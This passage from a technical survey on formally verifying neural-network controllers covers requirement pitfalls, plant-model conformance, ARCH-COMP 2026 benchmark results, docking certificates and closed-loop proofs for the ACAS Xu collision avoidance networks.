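| Stay in a set S | x(t) is in S for all t from t₁ to H | A pendulum's angle stays between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second | Any angle before 0.5 seconds |
| Monotonicity | if a ≤ b, then N(a) ≤ N(b) | Warmer water never makes the fan run slower | The fan is too slow at every temperature |
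| Robustness | if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then ‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖ ≤ δ | A small sensor error changes the steering angle by at most 1 degree | The steering angle is wrong with and without the error |

Over-approximation affects these types differently. To prove avoidance, a tool only has to show that the computed set misses U. To prove that the system reaches G, it usually shows that the whole set is inside G at one moment, which is harder when G is small. In the vehicle benchmark, simulated runs reach the target only at the last moment. The tool JuliaReach therefore checked the set at exactly 10 seconds instead of over the whole final time interval, which would have given a larger set.

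A monotonicity requirement relates two runs of the same network, but VNN-LIB can describe only one network at a time. To get around this, an engineer can merge two copies into a single network, but that doubles the number of neurons the tool has to analyse.

Robustness is popular because it requires little knowledge of the plant. Most tools check it only around a fixed input x̂, such as one recorded image. Robustness doesn't require the output at x̂ to be correct, and a network that always gives the same output is robust for any ε and δ.

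### Time limits and empty truths

When a requirement has a time limit, a proof of it may not cover the whole dangerous period. In the competition's cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead brakes suddenly from about 32 metres per second, and the car behind must keep a safe distance for five seconds. According to the benchmark's equations, the car ahead is still travelling at about 23 metres per second when the five seconds end. It needs roughly another 11 seconds to stop, which the requirement doesn't cover.

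The VerticalCAS requirement does not match the definition of a near mid-air collision, which Sasaki and colleagues give as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The encounter begins 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, but the requirement covers only the vertical distance during the first ten seconds. Any failure therefore occurs before the aircraft are in a near collision, and a run that passes could still lead to one in the remaining 15 seconds.

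A requirement can also be true only because the situation it covers never arises. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) gives the example "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement", which is true of any model in which no request ever occurs, even if a modelling error is what prevents requests.

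A more subtle case comes from their survey of people who knew temporal logic, a notation for statements about behaviour over time. The task was to formalise the requirement that a vehicle's speed v must climb above 100 within the first 30 seconds and then remain there for 20 seconds. One participant wrote:

◇[0,30] (v > 100 ⇒ □[0,20] v > 100)

Here ◇ means "at some moment in this interval", □ means "at every moment in this interval", and ⇒ means "implies". The formula is true of every possible journey, including one where the car stays parked. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment because its condition is false. If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, it is above 100 for the first 20, so the implication is true at the start. Replacing "implies" with "and" corrects the formula.

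Software can find some of these errors before anyone runs a verifier. Dokhanchi and colleagues checked 87 formulas from a study in which 30 people used a graphical specification tool. Five were always true or could never be true, nine contained a redundant part, and five contained a part that had no effect. The other 68 passed, but the check covers only their logic, so some may still express the wrong requirement. *STLSat* (2026) addresses contradictory requirements, which no controller could satisfy together. Its example is an irrigation controller with three requirements on water flow. Tools of this kind can decide in seconds whether a set like this is consistent, and some can identify the conflicting requirements.

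The same problem can affect a check of a network. If a conversion error puts the lower bound of an input above its upper bound, no input meets the condition, so the property holds for every network. An easy way to catch this is to have the tool produce an input that meets the condition. Another is to replace the conclusion with something obviously false and confirm that the proof now fails.

### Equations, disturbances and delay

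In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) modelled a car brake on a test bench. Their study shows the main choices in building a plant model. A hydraulic unit receives a pressure command and presses the pads against the disk. They modelled the braking torque with a physical formula that multiplies the pressure by the piston area, the disk radius and the friction coefficient. For the pressure, they tried both a simple equation based on how the hydraulic unit works and a network with 16 hidden neurons, trained on recordings as if those workings were unknown. The network needed a wider error band to cover the same recordings.

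The hydraulic unit takes 0.14 seconds to respond to a command, and in that time a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels almost 4 metres. Including the delay requires keeping the nine most recent pressures as state variables, so the model has ten state variables instead of two. Leaving out the delay would make the model easier to analyse, but every proof would then be about a brake that responds instantly.

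Disturbances are influences that the controller doesn't choose, such as wind or a pilot's decisions. The VerticalCAS requirement applies to every acceleration the pilot might choose within set limits. Some tools cannot follow all these choices efficiently, so the competition also allows them to assume that the pilot always picks the middle value or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For a starting climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified the system under the first assumption and falsified it under the second, so a report of "verified" is incomplete without the assumption about the pilot.

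### Checking the model against recordings

Conformance checking tests whether the recorded behaviour of a real plant lies inside the model's reachable sets. A model is reachset-conformant if, for every permitted starting state and sequence of commands, its reachable set at each time step contains every output the real plant could produce. Safety results then carry over from the model to the plant. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that engineers can check conformance only for a finite number of recordings, so they cannot prove it in general.

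If a recording falls outside the reachable sets, engineers can enlarge the model's uncertainty until the sets contain it. Lützow and colleagues fitted ordinary equations to their brake recordings. They then added an unknown but bounded error to each of six terms, and used linear programming to find bounds that covered every recorded point while keeping the reachable sets small. A similar step could have included the underwater vehicle's 0.6-metre model error in its proof.

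They recorded eight braking runs from 100 kilometres an hour, including one with a wet disk and one with a disk that had corroded for several days. Six runs determined the ranges, and the resulting sets also contained the other two. The statistical guarantee is much weaker than this sounds. If engineers fit n ranges to m recordings, the expected probability that the sets contain a whole new run is at least

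1 − n / (m + 1)

With six ranges and six recordings, this gives a guarantee of one in seven, or about 14%. A 95% guarantee would take 119 recordings. Lützow and colleagues say that a useful guarantee needs many more tests, and that these should use varied commands because all eight runs used the same command.

The guarantee applies only to new runs that resemble the recorded ones. When the researchers doubled a gain in the brake's pressure controller, the old sets missed part of the next recording, between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. A neural network that replaces an older controller can cause the same problem, because it may give commands that the plant never received during recording. Once the plant model is conformant for those commands too, it remains valid when the network is added to the loop. Lützow and colleagues proved that joining conformant models in a feedback loop produces a conformant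 model, as long as each command depends only on earlier outputs.

Some requirements need a stronger form of conformance. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) distinguish three forms in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*. Reachset conformance is checked at each moment separately, which is enough when the requirement is to avoid a set of states. Trace conformance requires a single run of the model to reproduce a whole recording. It is needed for requirements that link different moments, such as "every request gets an acknowledgement". Simulation conformance also requires the run to match the plant's internal states, so engineers have to measure those too.

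A resting pendulum shows why the first two differ. Suppose one nudge moves it to +a or −a, where it stays for the next two measurements. The reachable set at each measurement contains both positions, so a recording that jumps from +a to −a passes the moment-by-moment check, although no run of the model can produce it. In simulations of a swinging pendulum, the reachable sets of models fitted for reachset conformance contained 99% of new runs moment by moment, but the models could not reproduce any of those runs as a whole.

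### One controller with two verdicts

The competition's single-pendulum benchmark shows how much can depend on a seemingly minor modelling choice. A network applies torque to an inverted pendulum, which starts 1 to 1.175 radians from upright with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. Between 0.5 and 1 second, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian. The benchmark specifies that the network runs every 0.05 seconds and that its command is held constant between runs.

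CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach modelled the loop this way and verified the requirement. A fourth tool, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, in which the torque changes at every instant as the pendulum moves. It falsified the requirement for the same network with a simulation from the largest starting angle and velocity, in which the pendulum was still more than 1 radian from upright at 0.5 seconds.

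The two verdicts don't contradict each other, because they concern different systems. Sasaki and colleagues don't explain why holding the command helps, even though one might expect continuous feedback to work better. One plausible reason is that the network pushes hardest at the start, and holding the command prolongs the stronger push slightly.

If the real controller holds its command for 0.05 seconds, the falsification does not apply to it. But the pendulum meets the requirement by such a small margin that a timing change of at most one control period reverses the result. An engineer using this controller would have good reason to repeat the proof with slightly longer and shorter control periods, and to allow for some delay before the torque takes effect.

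## Computing reachable sets on twelve shared benchmarks

Once engineers have settled the requirement and the plant model, a tool can compute which states the loop can reach. ARCH-COMP, the yearly comparison that Sasaki and colleagues describe, is the best place to see how well this works, because every tool attempts the same twelve problems on the same computer.

### One control period, step by step

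In each control period, the tool encloses the network's possible commands, encloses the plant's motion under those commands, and joins the two results.

For the commands, the tool CROWN-Reach bounds each neuron with two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, the upper line joins the neuron's outputs at the two ends. The lower line is αz, where the tool can choose any slope α between 0 and 1 to tighten the final result. Combining these lines layer by layer puts the whole network between two linear functions of the state:

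A₁x + b₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ A₂x + b₂

The loop worked by hand earlier shows what this gains. Its plant is x' = x + 0.5u, and its two ReLU neurons together compute u = −x. Suppose x lies in [−1, 3], so that both neurons bend inside the interval. With good choices of α, the lines give

−0.75x − 0.75 ≤ u ≤ −1.25x + 0.75

Substituting these bounds into the plant puts x' between 0.625x − 0.375 and 0.375x + 0.375, so x' lies in [−1, 1.5]. The true range is [−0.5, 1.5]. Interval arithmetic, which treats x and u as independent, gives [−2.5, 3.5].

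Other tools pass a geometric shape through the network. A zonotope has a centre c and direction vectors g₁ to gₘ, called generators. It contains every point c + a₁g₁ + … + aₘgₘ whose coefficients all lie between −1 and 1. It is a simpler version of the star sets used for the underwater vehicle. A zonotope has flat sides, so it fits a curved set badly. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products and powers of the coefficients, such as a₁a₂ or a₁², so they can follow a curve. JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes for the network, and CORA uses polynomial ones.

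JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach use Taylor models for the plant. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For example, when an angle θ is within half a radian of zero, sin θ is enclosed by the polynomial θ − θ³/6 plus the interval [−0.0003, 0.0003]. The polynomial for the plant's motion includes time as a variable, so the enclosure also covers the moments between two runs of the network.

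The tool must then join the results without losing track of which command belongs to which state. CROWN-Reach does this by combining the network's linear bounds with the Taylor model symbolically, much as in the small example. Tools that use different shapes for the network and the plant must convert between them. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) points out that a tool can preserve the link between states and commands during these conversions and still lose it inside the network. Its method gives each source of uncertainty a symbol and keeps that symbol throughout the control loop.

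The resulting set becomes the starting set for the next period. Most tools have to simplify it first, which causes the wrapping effect described earlier. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that upright boxes accumulate this error when the set rotates, for example because a vehicle is turning.

immrax takes a shortcut. In its simplest form, it treats the lower and upper bounds of all the variables as the state of a larger system and simulates that system once. The simulated path encloses every run of the original loop, which helps to explain why immrax needs only a few hundredths of a second on some benchmarks.

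In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) solve an equation for a function of the state that is positive wherever the system stays safe in the worst case, instead of using these shapes. This can give much less conservative answers, but solvers usually compute the function on a grid of states, which limits them to plants with few variables.

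### What splitting buys

If the tool cuts the interval [−1, 3] at zero, each ReLU neuron is a straight line on each piece, and the computed range becomes exact. With smooth functions the improvement is gradual, and halving an interval cuts the gap between the curve and a well-chosen straight line to about a quarter. The pieces are independent, so a tool can process them in parallel. Li and colleagues report that their verifier handles tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor.

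The number of pieces multiplies with every variable that is split, so tools are designed to split only where it helps. Some measure how strongly the network's output responds to each input, and others compare the computed set with simulated runs to see where it is too large.

The competition's quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) shows how much this matters. Six of its twelve state variables are uncertain at the start. CROWN-Reach split each of the three position ranges into eight and one velocity range into two, and left the other two velocity ranges whole. This produced 1,024 pieces, whereas splitting all six ranges into eight would have produced 262,144.

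### The 2026 results

Four tools took part in 2026, and all ran on a server with a 64-core processor. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The organisers do not rank the tools, and they warn that the choice of benchmarks may favour some of them.

The table gives each verdict and the time in seconds. A dash means there is no published result. VerticalCAS has several sub-cases and comes later.

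| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Verified, 3.2 | Verified, 2.9 | Verified, 0.1 | Verified, 0.5 |
| Cart on a spring: stay in range | Verified, 9.0 | Verified, 2.9 | – | Verified, 66 |
| Cart on a spring: reach target (two networks) | Verified, 2.4 and 4.7 | Verified, 5.9 and 7.1 | Verified, 0.04 each | Verified, 0.1 each |
| Unicycle (wheeled vehicle) | Verified, 8.0 | Verified, 10.5 | – | Verified, 7.1 |
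| Single pendulum | Verified, 4.1 | Verified, 0.6 | Falsified, 0.03 | Verified, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, looser limits | Unresolved | Verified, 67 | – | Verified, 825 |
| Double pendulum, tighter limits | Falsified, 5.6 | Falsified, 1.2 | – | Falsified, 0.4 |
| Airplane | Falsified, 6.8 | Falsified, 6.1 | – | Falsified, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | Verified, 5.2 | Verified, 3.2 | Contradictory | Verified, 7.2 |
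| Quadrotor | Verified, 33 | Verified, 3,466 | – | Unresolved |
| Navigation, ordinary training | Verified, 412 | Verified, 135 | – | Unresolved |
| Navigation, set-based training | Verified, 2.3 | Verified, 22 | Verified, 33 | Verified, 7.6 |
| Cart-pole | Verified from a smaller start set, 227 | Unresolved | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | Unresolved | – | – | Unresolved |

The verdicts have hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became faster after its developers rewrote parts of it. The tools used to be more varied. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) also lists GoTube, which offers a statistical guarantee at a chosen confidence level. GoTube does not accumulate over-approximation errors from one time step to the next, but its "verified" verdict is weaker than a proof.

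Within a five-second run, the quadrotor has to climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes. One likely reason is that polynomial zonotopes lose less accuracy over 50 control periods, so CORA has less need to split. JuliaReach was not precise enough for the full problem, but it succeeded when the starting ranges of six variables were narrowed from ±0.4 to ±0.004. Its proof therefore covers only a trillionth of the original starting volume.

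In the cart-pole benchmark, a network moves a cart to balance an upright pole. From eight to ten seconds, the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity must stay within 0.001 of zero. CORA proved this only after each of the four starting ranges was shrunk to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the starting volume. The plant has only four state variables, but the network runs every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second proof covers about 500 control periods. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency is why most tools fail on this benchmark.

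Falsification takes only seconds because a single run that breaks the requirement is enough to disprove it. CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the requirement, CORA repeats that run with set-based methods, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors and so can't prove the violation.

For the airplane, JuliaReach started from the highest value of every variable and found a violation within 0.7 seconds, when the aircraft had drifted too far sideways. A violation is likely in this benchmark because the aircraft's three angles can start as high as 1 radian, the most the requirement allows. The model also sets the mass, the moments of inertia and gravity to 1, so the failure is weak evidence about real aircraft.

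In the double-pendulum benchmark, the network called "more robust" fails and the one called "less robust" passes, but they have different requirements. The first must keep all angles and angular velocities between −1.5 and 1.5, while the second must keep them only between −1.7 and 2.

The immrax result for attitude control, in which a network turns a rigid body, should count as neither a verification nor a falsification, because the accounts of it conflict. The results table marks the requirement as falsified, and a later passage lists this benchmark as one where immrax's assumption of continuous feedback changes the outcome. But according to the paragraph on the run, immrax verified the requirement.

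### Training a network that is easier to verify

The navigation benchmark shows that the same task can be easy or hard to verify depending on how engineers trained the network. A robot starts near the point (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle between 1 and 2 in both coordinates, and must be close to the origin after six seconds. The competition provides two networks with the same architecture (two hidden layers of 64 neurons), one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training.

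Set-based training feeds the network a small zonotope around each state, where ordinary training feeds it the state alone. The network produces a set of outputs, and the training program adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the target and to make the set smaller. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) measures the size of a zonotope by the square root of the sum of the squares of its generators' entries, because computing its volume would take too long.

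*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this to actor-critic methods, in which a second network, the critic, estimates future reward. The program first trains the critic on sets of states and commands, then passes a set of gradients back through the critic into the controller. The resulting controller gives similar commands for similar states, so a verification tool adds less error each time it encloses the network's output.

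CORA took 412 seconds, with repeated splitting, to verify the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the ordinary network and 25 for the set-trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained network, and immrax has a published result only for that one. The CORA team also developed the training method, but CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach did better on the set-trained network too. These results cover one pair of networks on one simple task, and the competition does not compare how well the two robots drive. An engineer who can retrain the controller should probably try set-based training before buying a faster computer.

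### VerticalCAS and the pilot's choice

In VerticalCAS, an aircraft is about 130 feet above an intruder and descending towards it. It must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for the next ten seconds. Once a second, one of nine small networks, chosen according to the previous advisory, scores the nine possible advisories, and the pilot receives the highest-scoring one. The pilot then picks one of up to three permitted accelerations.

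The requirement covers every choice of acceleration, but the published results use the two fixed rules described earlier: always choose the middle acceleration, or always choose the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Choosing among three accelerations each second for ten seconds allows up to 59,049 sequences, and each rule covers only one of them for a given start. The second rule may not be the worst case, because a choice that looks safer now could lead to a state in which the network gives worse advice.

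A "verified" result under either rule therefore doesn't prove the original requirement, but a "falsified" result disproves it, because a real pilot could follow the same rule. CORA and CROWN-Reach tested four starting descent rates. Their combined results under the two rules show that the requirement fails at 22.5, 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second. Whether it holds at 19.5 is still unknown, because the tools verified it only under those two rules.

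No network could have prevented two of these failures. The strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark is a third of gravity, or about 10.7 feet per second squared. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and uses this acceleration immediately, the benchmark's equations put it only 99.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds, which is too close to meet the requirement. If it starts out descending at 28.5 feet per second, it ends up even closer.

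At 22.5 feet per second, the outcome depends on which acceleration the pilot chooses. If the network advises a climb at once, the middle acceleration keeps the aircraft at least 102 feet away, while the weakest lets it come within 98 feet. An engineer should check whether the best possible command would have avoided a failure like this before blaming the controller.

### Splitting inside the loop

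Two methods published in 2026 are designed to reduce the error that builds up over many steps. CLIPPER, the tool in *Closing the Loop*, treats the whole run as one large network. It bounds the plant's nonlinear terms with linear functions, as other verifiers do for neurons, so it can trace a bound on a late state back to the start. If the bound is too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron's input range or the set of states at any step. With 96 pieces in each case, splitting intermediate states as well gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

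Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on discrete-time versions of 12 instances from the 2025 competition. CLIPPER certified six of the eight requirements that hold. On the unicycle, it took 79 seconds and CORA took 13. Two older tools that use mixed-integer solvers were much slower: one took 66 minutes and the other took four and a half hours. CLIPPER stores its sets as axis-aligned boxes, which is probably why it is slower than CORA when a vehicle turns. No tool could settle the quadrotor or docking instances.

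These results do not carry over directly to the original benchmarks. The comparison approximates each differential equation with Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during a step. Under this approximation, sampled runs of the single pendulum and of two cart-on-a-spring instances break requirements that three competition tools verified for the original equations. Long Euler steps add energy to an oscillation. With the printed step of 0.5 seconds, the swing of a cart moving freely on its spring would triple in five seconds, while in the original equations it stays constant.

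The remaining cart instance has a printed time step of one second. With that step, the cart would leave its permitted range on the third step whatever the network did. Five tools certified it anyway, so they probably used a shorter step.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) computes reachable sets forwards from the starting states for most of the run and backwards from the goal or the dangerous states for the last few steps. Proving that the system avoids danger requires that the forward set never contain a dangerous state and, where the two computations meet, contain no state that might still lead to one. Proving that the system reaches the goal requires that the forward set lie inside a set of states that are certain to reach it.

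Whether FABRIC saves time depends on the problem. For the largest unicycle network, it reduced the time for checking both properties from 49 minutes to 13. For the cart on a spring, the time rose from a few seconds to between 17 and 26 seconds. For attitude control, the time roughly doubled, because each backward step takes more computation than a forward one.

### Spacecraft docking

In the docking benchmark, a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaches another one that does not manoeuvre. For 40 seconds it must respect a speed limit that becomes stricter as it gets closer:

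speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n · distance, with n = 0.001027

Distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second. The plant is linear and has only four state variables. Simulations suggest that the network, which has two layers of 256 neurons, obeys the limit, but no tool has proved that it does.

Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit, which is the only nonlinear requirement in the competition. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the boundary of the safe region is curved. A tool that encloses the states in a box has to compare the highest speed in the box with the limit at the shortest distance, even if no single state has both.

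The starting set leaves almost no room for this. At its closest corner, 99 metres from the target, the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second, and the highest starting speed is 0.396. A thrust of 0.1 newtons for one second changes the speed by up to 0.008, which is more than the margin. When JuliaReach halved the range of starting velocities, the highest starting speed fell to 0.198, and the proof took seven seconds.

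The nonlinear speed limit can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's computed set "explodes over time" even in the plot of the spacecraft's position, which does not involve that limit. The starting region is 36 metres wide in both directions, so CORA also has to enclose the outputs of a fairly large network over a wide range of inputs.

Certificates have achieved more on docking, though with other networks. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, trained a controller with two layers of 20 neurons together with a second network V that serves as its certificate. V must satisfy three conditions, for some numbers α > β and ε > 0:

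- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state
- if V(x) ≤ β and x is outside the goal, V falls by at least ε in the next step

V starts at or below β and can only fall until the spacecraft docks, so the spacecraft never reaches an unsafe state. Because V has a lower bound, it can't keep falling forever, and the spacecraft must eventually reach the goal. This proves safety and docking with no time limit. The researchers replaced the curved speed limit with linear bounds so that the solver Marabou could handle it. Whenever Marabou found a counterexample, they added nearby states to the training data and retrained both networks.

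Only one of 25 attempts with plain certificates of this kind succeeded within 12 hours. Across these attempts, the maximum starting distance from the target ranged from 1 to 5 metres in each direction. Mandal and colleagues then fixed V's values in the goal and unsafe regions in advance, so that there was less to learn in training. This worked for distances up to 3 metres.

To cover more distant starting positions, they chained several controllers together. The first docks from nearby, the next brings the spacecraft from further away into the region that the first certificate covers, and so on. Five controllers covered starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction, while the competition starts at 70 metres. Training and checking took a little under six hours in total.

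The guarantee of eventual docking is also weak, because the researchers set ε to 0.0000001, which allows V to take ten million steps to fall by 1. In simulations, most networks took around 50 to 60 steps on average to dock. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) proves a specific docking time by requiring a quadratic certificate to shrink by a fixed factor at every step, and the proof assistant Lean checks the argument. But its controller appears to be a linear formula instead of a network, and its model puts no limit on thrust.

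*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) compares methods on the same docking problem. Reachability analysis produced no guarantee. Certificates and k-induction each produced one, but only after the researchers had trained the network with verification in mind. K-induction reasons about any k consecutive steps instead of the whole run.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) comes closest to the competition's problem. It proves safety and docking from a starting region that contains the competition's. Its controllers choose from a fixed list of actions, and it repairs them by changing the action in individual cells. One controller had shown no failures in simulation but needed changes in five cells before the proof succeeded, while another needed none. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*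 (2026) also keeps the competition's plant but builds a new controller, in which a network adds corrections to a conventional linear controller. The competition's own docking network is still unresolved.

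## Covering the whole operating range of an aircraft collision avoidance system

Most proofs in the yearly competition start from a small region of states, and the tools often fail when that region grows. An aircraft collision avoidance system needs a proof that covers a very large region, because another aircraft can approach from any direction, on any heading and at almost any speed. Researchers have tried hardest to produce such a proof for ACAS Xu.

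### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a family of systems intended to succeed the collision avoidance equipment on today's airliners. It advises the aircraft carrying it (the ownship) how to avoid another aircraft (the intruder). The networks studied here handle only its turn advice.

The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which every action leads to various next states with known probabilities and every outcome has a cost. From this model a computer calculates the expected cost of each piece of advice in each situation and stores the results in a table. Seven quantities describe a situation:

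- the distance ρ to the intruder
- the direction θ of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading ψ, measured from the ownship's heading
- the speeds of the ownship and the intruder
- the time τ until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically
- the previous advisory

The system can issue five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second. Once a second, it looks up the cost of each advisory and issues the one with the lowest cost.

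The table needs more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a smaller replacement made up of 45 neural networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and the five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as input, has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and returns five scores. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes. The networks are public, have few inputs and do a job where mistakes could kill people, which helps to explain why they became the field's standard test.

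The 45 networks are also an early prototype. According to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), the US Federal Aviation Administration was exploring the design at the time. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that the operational system uses lookup tables instead, and compares five of the networks with these tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the tables give "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where the tables order a turn.

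Some of this gap may come from changes to the tables since the networks were trained. The tables that Boniol and colleagues used have ten values of τ, while the networks have nine. Either way, a collision caused by these networks is not evidence that the fielded system would cause one.

### The ten properties of 2017

Katz and colleagues wrote ten open-loop properties for the networks and built a solver, Reluplex, to check them. The solver treats the input and output of each ReLU neuron as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from max(0, input). It first finds values that satisfy all the linear equations and bounds, then repairs the neurons whose outputs are wrong. If it has repaired the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into one case where the neuron is active and one where its output is zero.

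Splitting on all 300 neurons would give 2³⁰⁰ cases. In the single-network checks that finished, splits were nested at most 69 deep. The hardest property still took about 110 hours. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic and monitors the rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

| | Situation | Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
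| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 |
| 2 | Same as 1 | Clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Fails for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead, flying towards the ownship | Not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly | Not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved |
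| 6 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Fails |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |

The researchers decided that the failures of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The failure of property 8 was a real disagreement with the lookup table, which they planned to correct by retraining.

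A network can satisfy these properties and still let aircraft collide. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies towards it at 960 or more. If both are at the same altitude, they come within 500 feet of each other, a near mid-air collision, in less than 0.7 seconds. A strong turn moves the ownship about a dozen feet to the side in that time, so no turn would help, but advising any turn satisfies the property. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call the 2017 properties "only sanity checks".

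The properties may not describe what the designers wanted. Boniol and colleagues checked all ten on the lookup tables and found that properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 each fail on at least two of the five tables. These failures are less serious than they sound. Katz and colleagues required properties 5 and 7 only when the previous advisory was clear of conflict, and the table for that case satisfies both. Properties 1 and 2 are about scores, which the compressed tables in the 2026 study do not store, so that study must have checked slightly different versions of them.

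### Why the closed loop is hard

To prove that the aircraft stay apart, a tool has to follow the network and the motion of both aircraft together, second by second. Several features of ACAS Xu make this harder than verifying the competition benchmarks.

Each advisory determines which of the networks runs a second later, so if a set of states can lead to several advisories, the tool must follow a separate branch for each. With five possible advisories each second, there are up to 5¹⁵⁰ sequences after 150 seconds, a number with 105 digits.

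The networks should work from a distance of 60,760 feet, about ten nautical miles, with the ownship flying at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. Slow aircraft need minutes to cover that distance, so an encounter can last minutes, and over-approximation errors can build up at every step.

The direction θ also causes a problem, because it runs from −180 to 180 degrees and both ends mean "directly behind". When an intruder drifts across the line behind the ownship, the network's input jumps from one end of the range to the other even though the aircraft hardly move relative to each other. In one 159-second run that ends in a near collision, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right at such a jump, about 17 seconds before the end.

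The networks take a distance and angles as inputs, but the motion of the aircraft is easiest to calculate with x and y positions. A verification tool therefore has to convert every set of positions into a set of distances and angles, and each conversion can make the set larger.

### Forward from limited starts

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, kept the original networks but restricted the encounters. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, so only five of the 45 networks are needed. The ownship flies at 700 feet per second, and the intruder flies in a straight line at 600. The intruder first appears 8,000 feet away, and the analysis covers 20 seconds. A head-on intruder at these speeds gets within 500 feet in about six seconds, so the networks have much less time to act than if it had first appeared ten nautical miles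 away.

The researchers divided the 8,000-foot circle into 629 arcs and the intruder's possible headings into 316 ranges, which gave 198,764 starting cells. For each cell, their tool enclosed the motion of the aircraft in boxes, ten for each second, and used interval methods to find every advisory the network might issue. To limit the number of branches, it merged boxes with the same advisory, keeping at most five at the end of each second. If it could not prove a cell safe, it split the cell into eight and tried again, up to twice.

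The tool ran for about 12 days on a 24-core machine and proved that the aircraft stay apart for 90.3% of the possible starting conditions. The other 9.7% are unresolved, and most of them involve an intruder approaching from the front left or front right. Clavière and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could carry a map of the unresolved conditions and switch to a more robust controller when it encounters one of them.

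Julian and Kochenderfer simplified the system itself. Their HorizontalCAS is a public imitation of an early version of ACAS Xu. It uses 40 networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. They fixed the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, and trained the networks on x and y positions to avoid converting them to angles.

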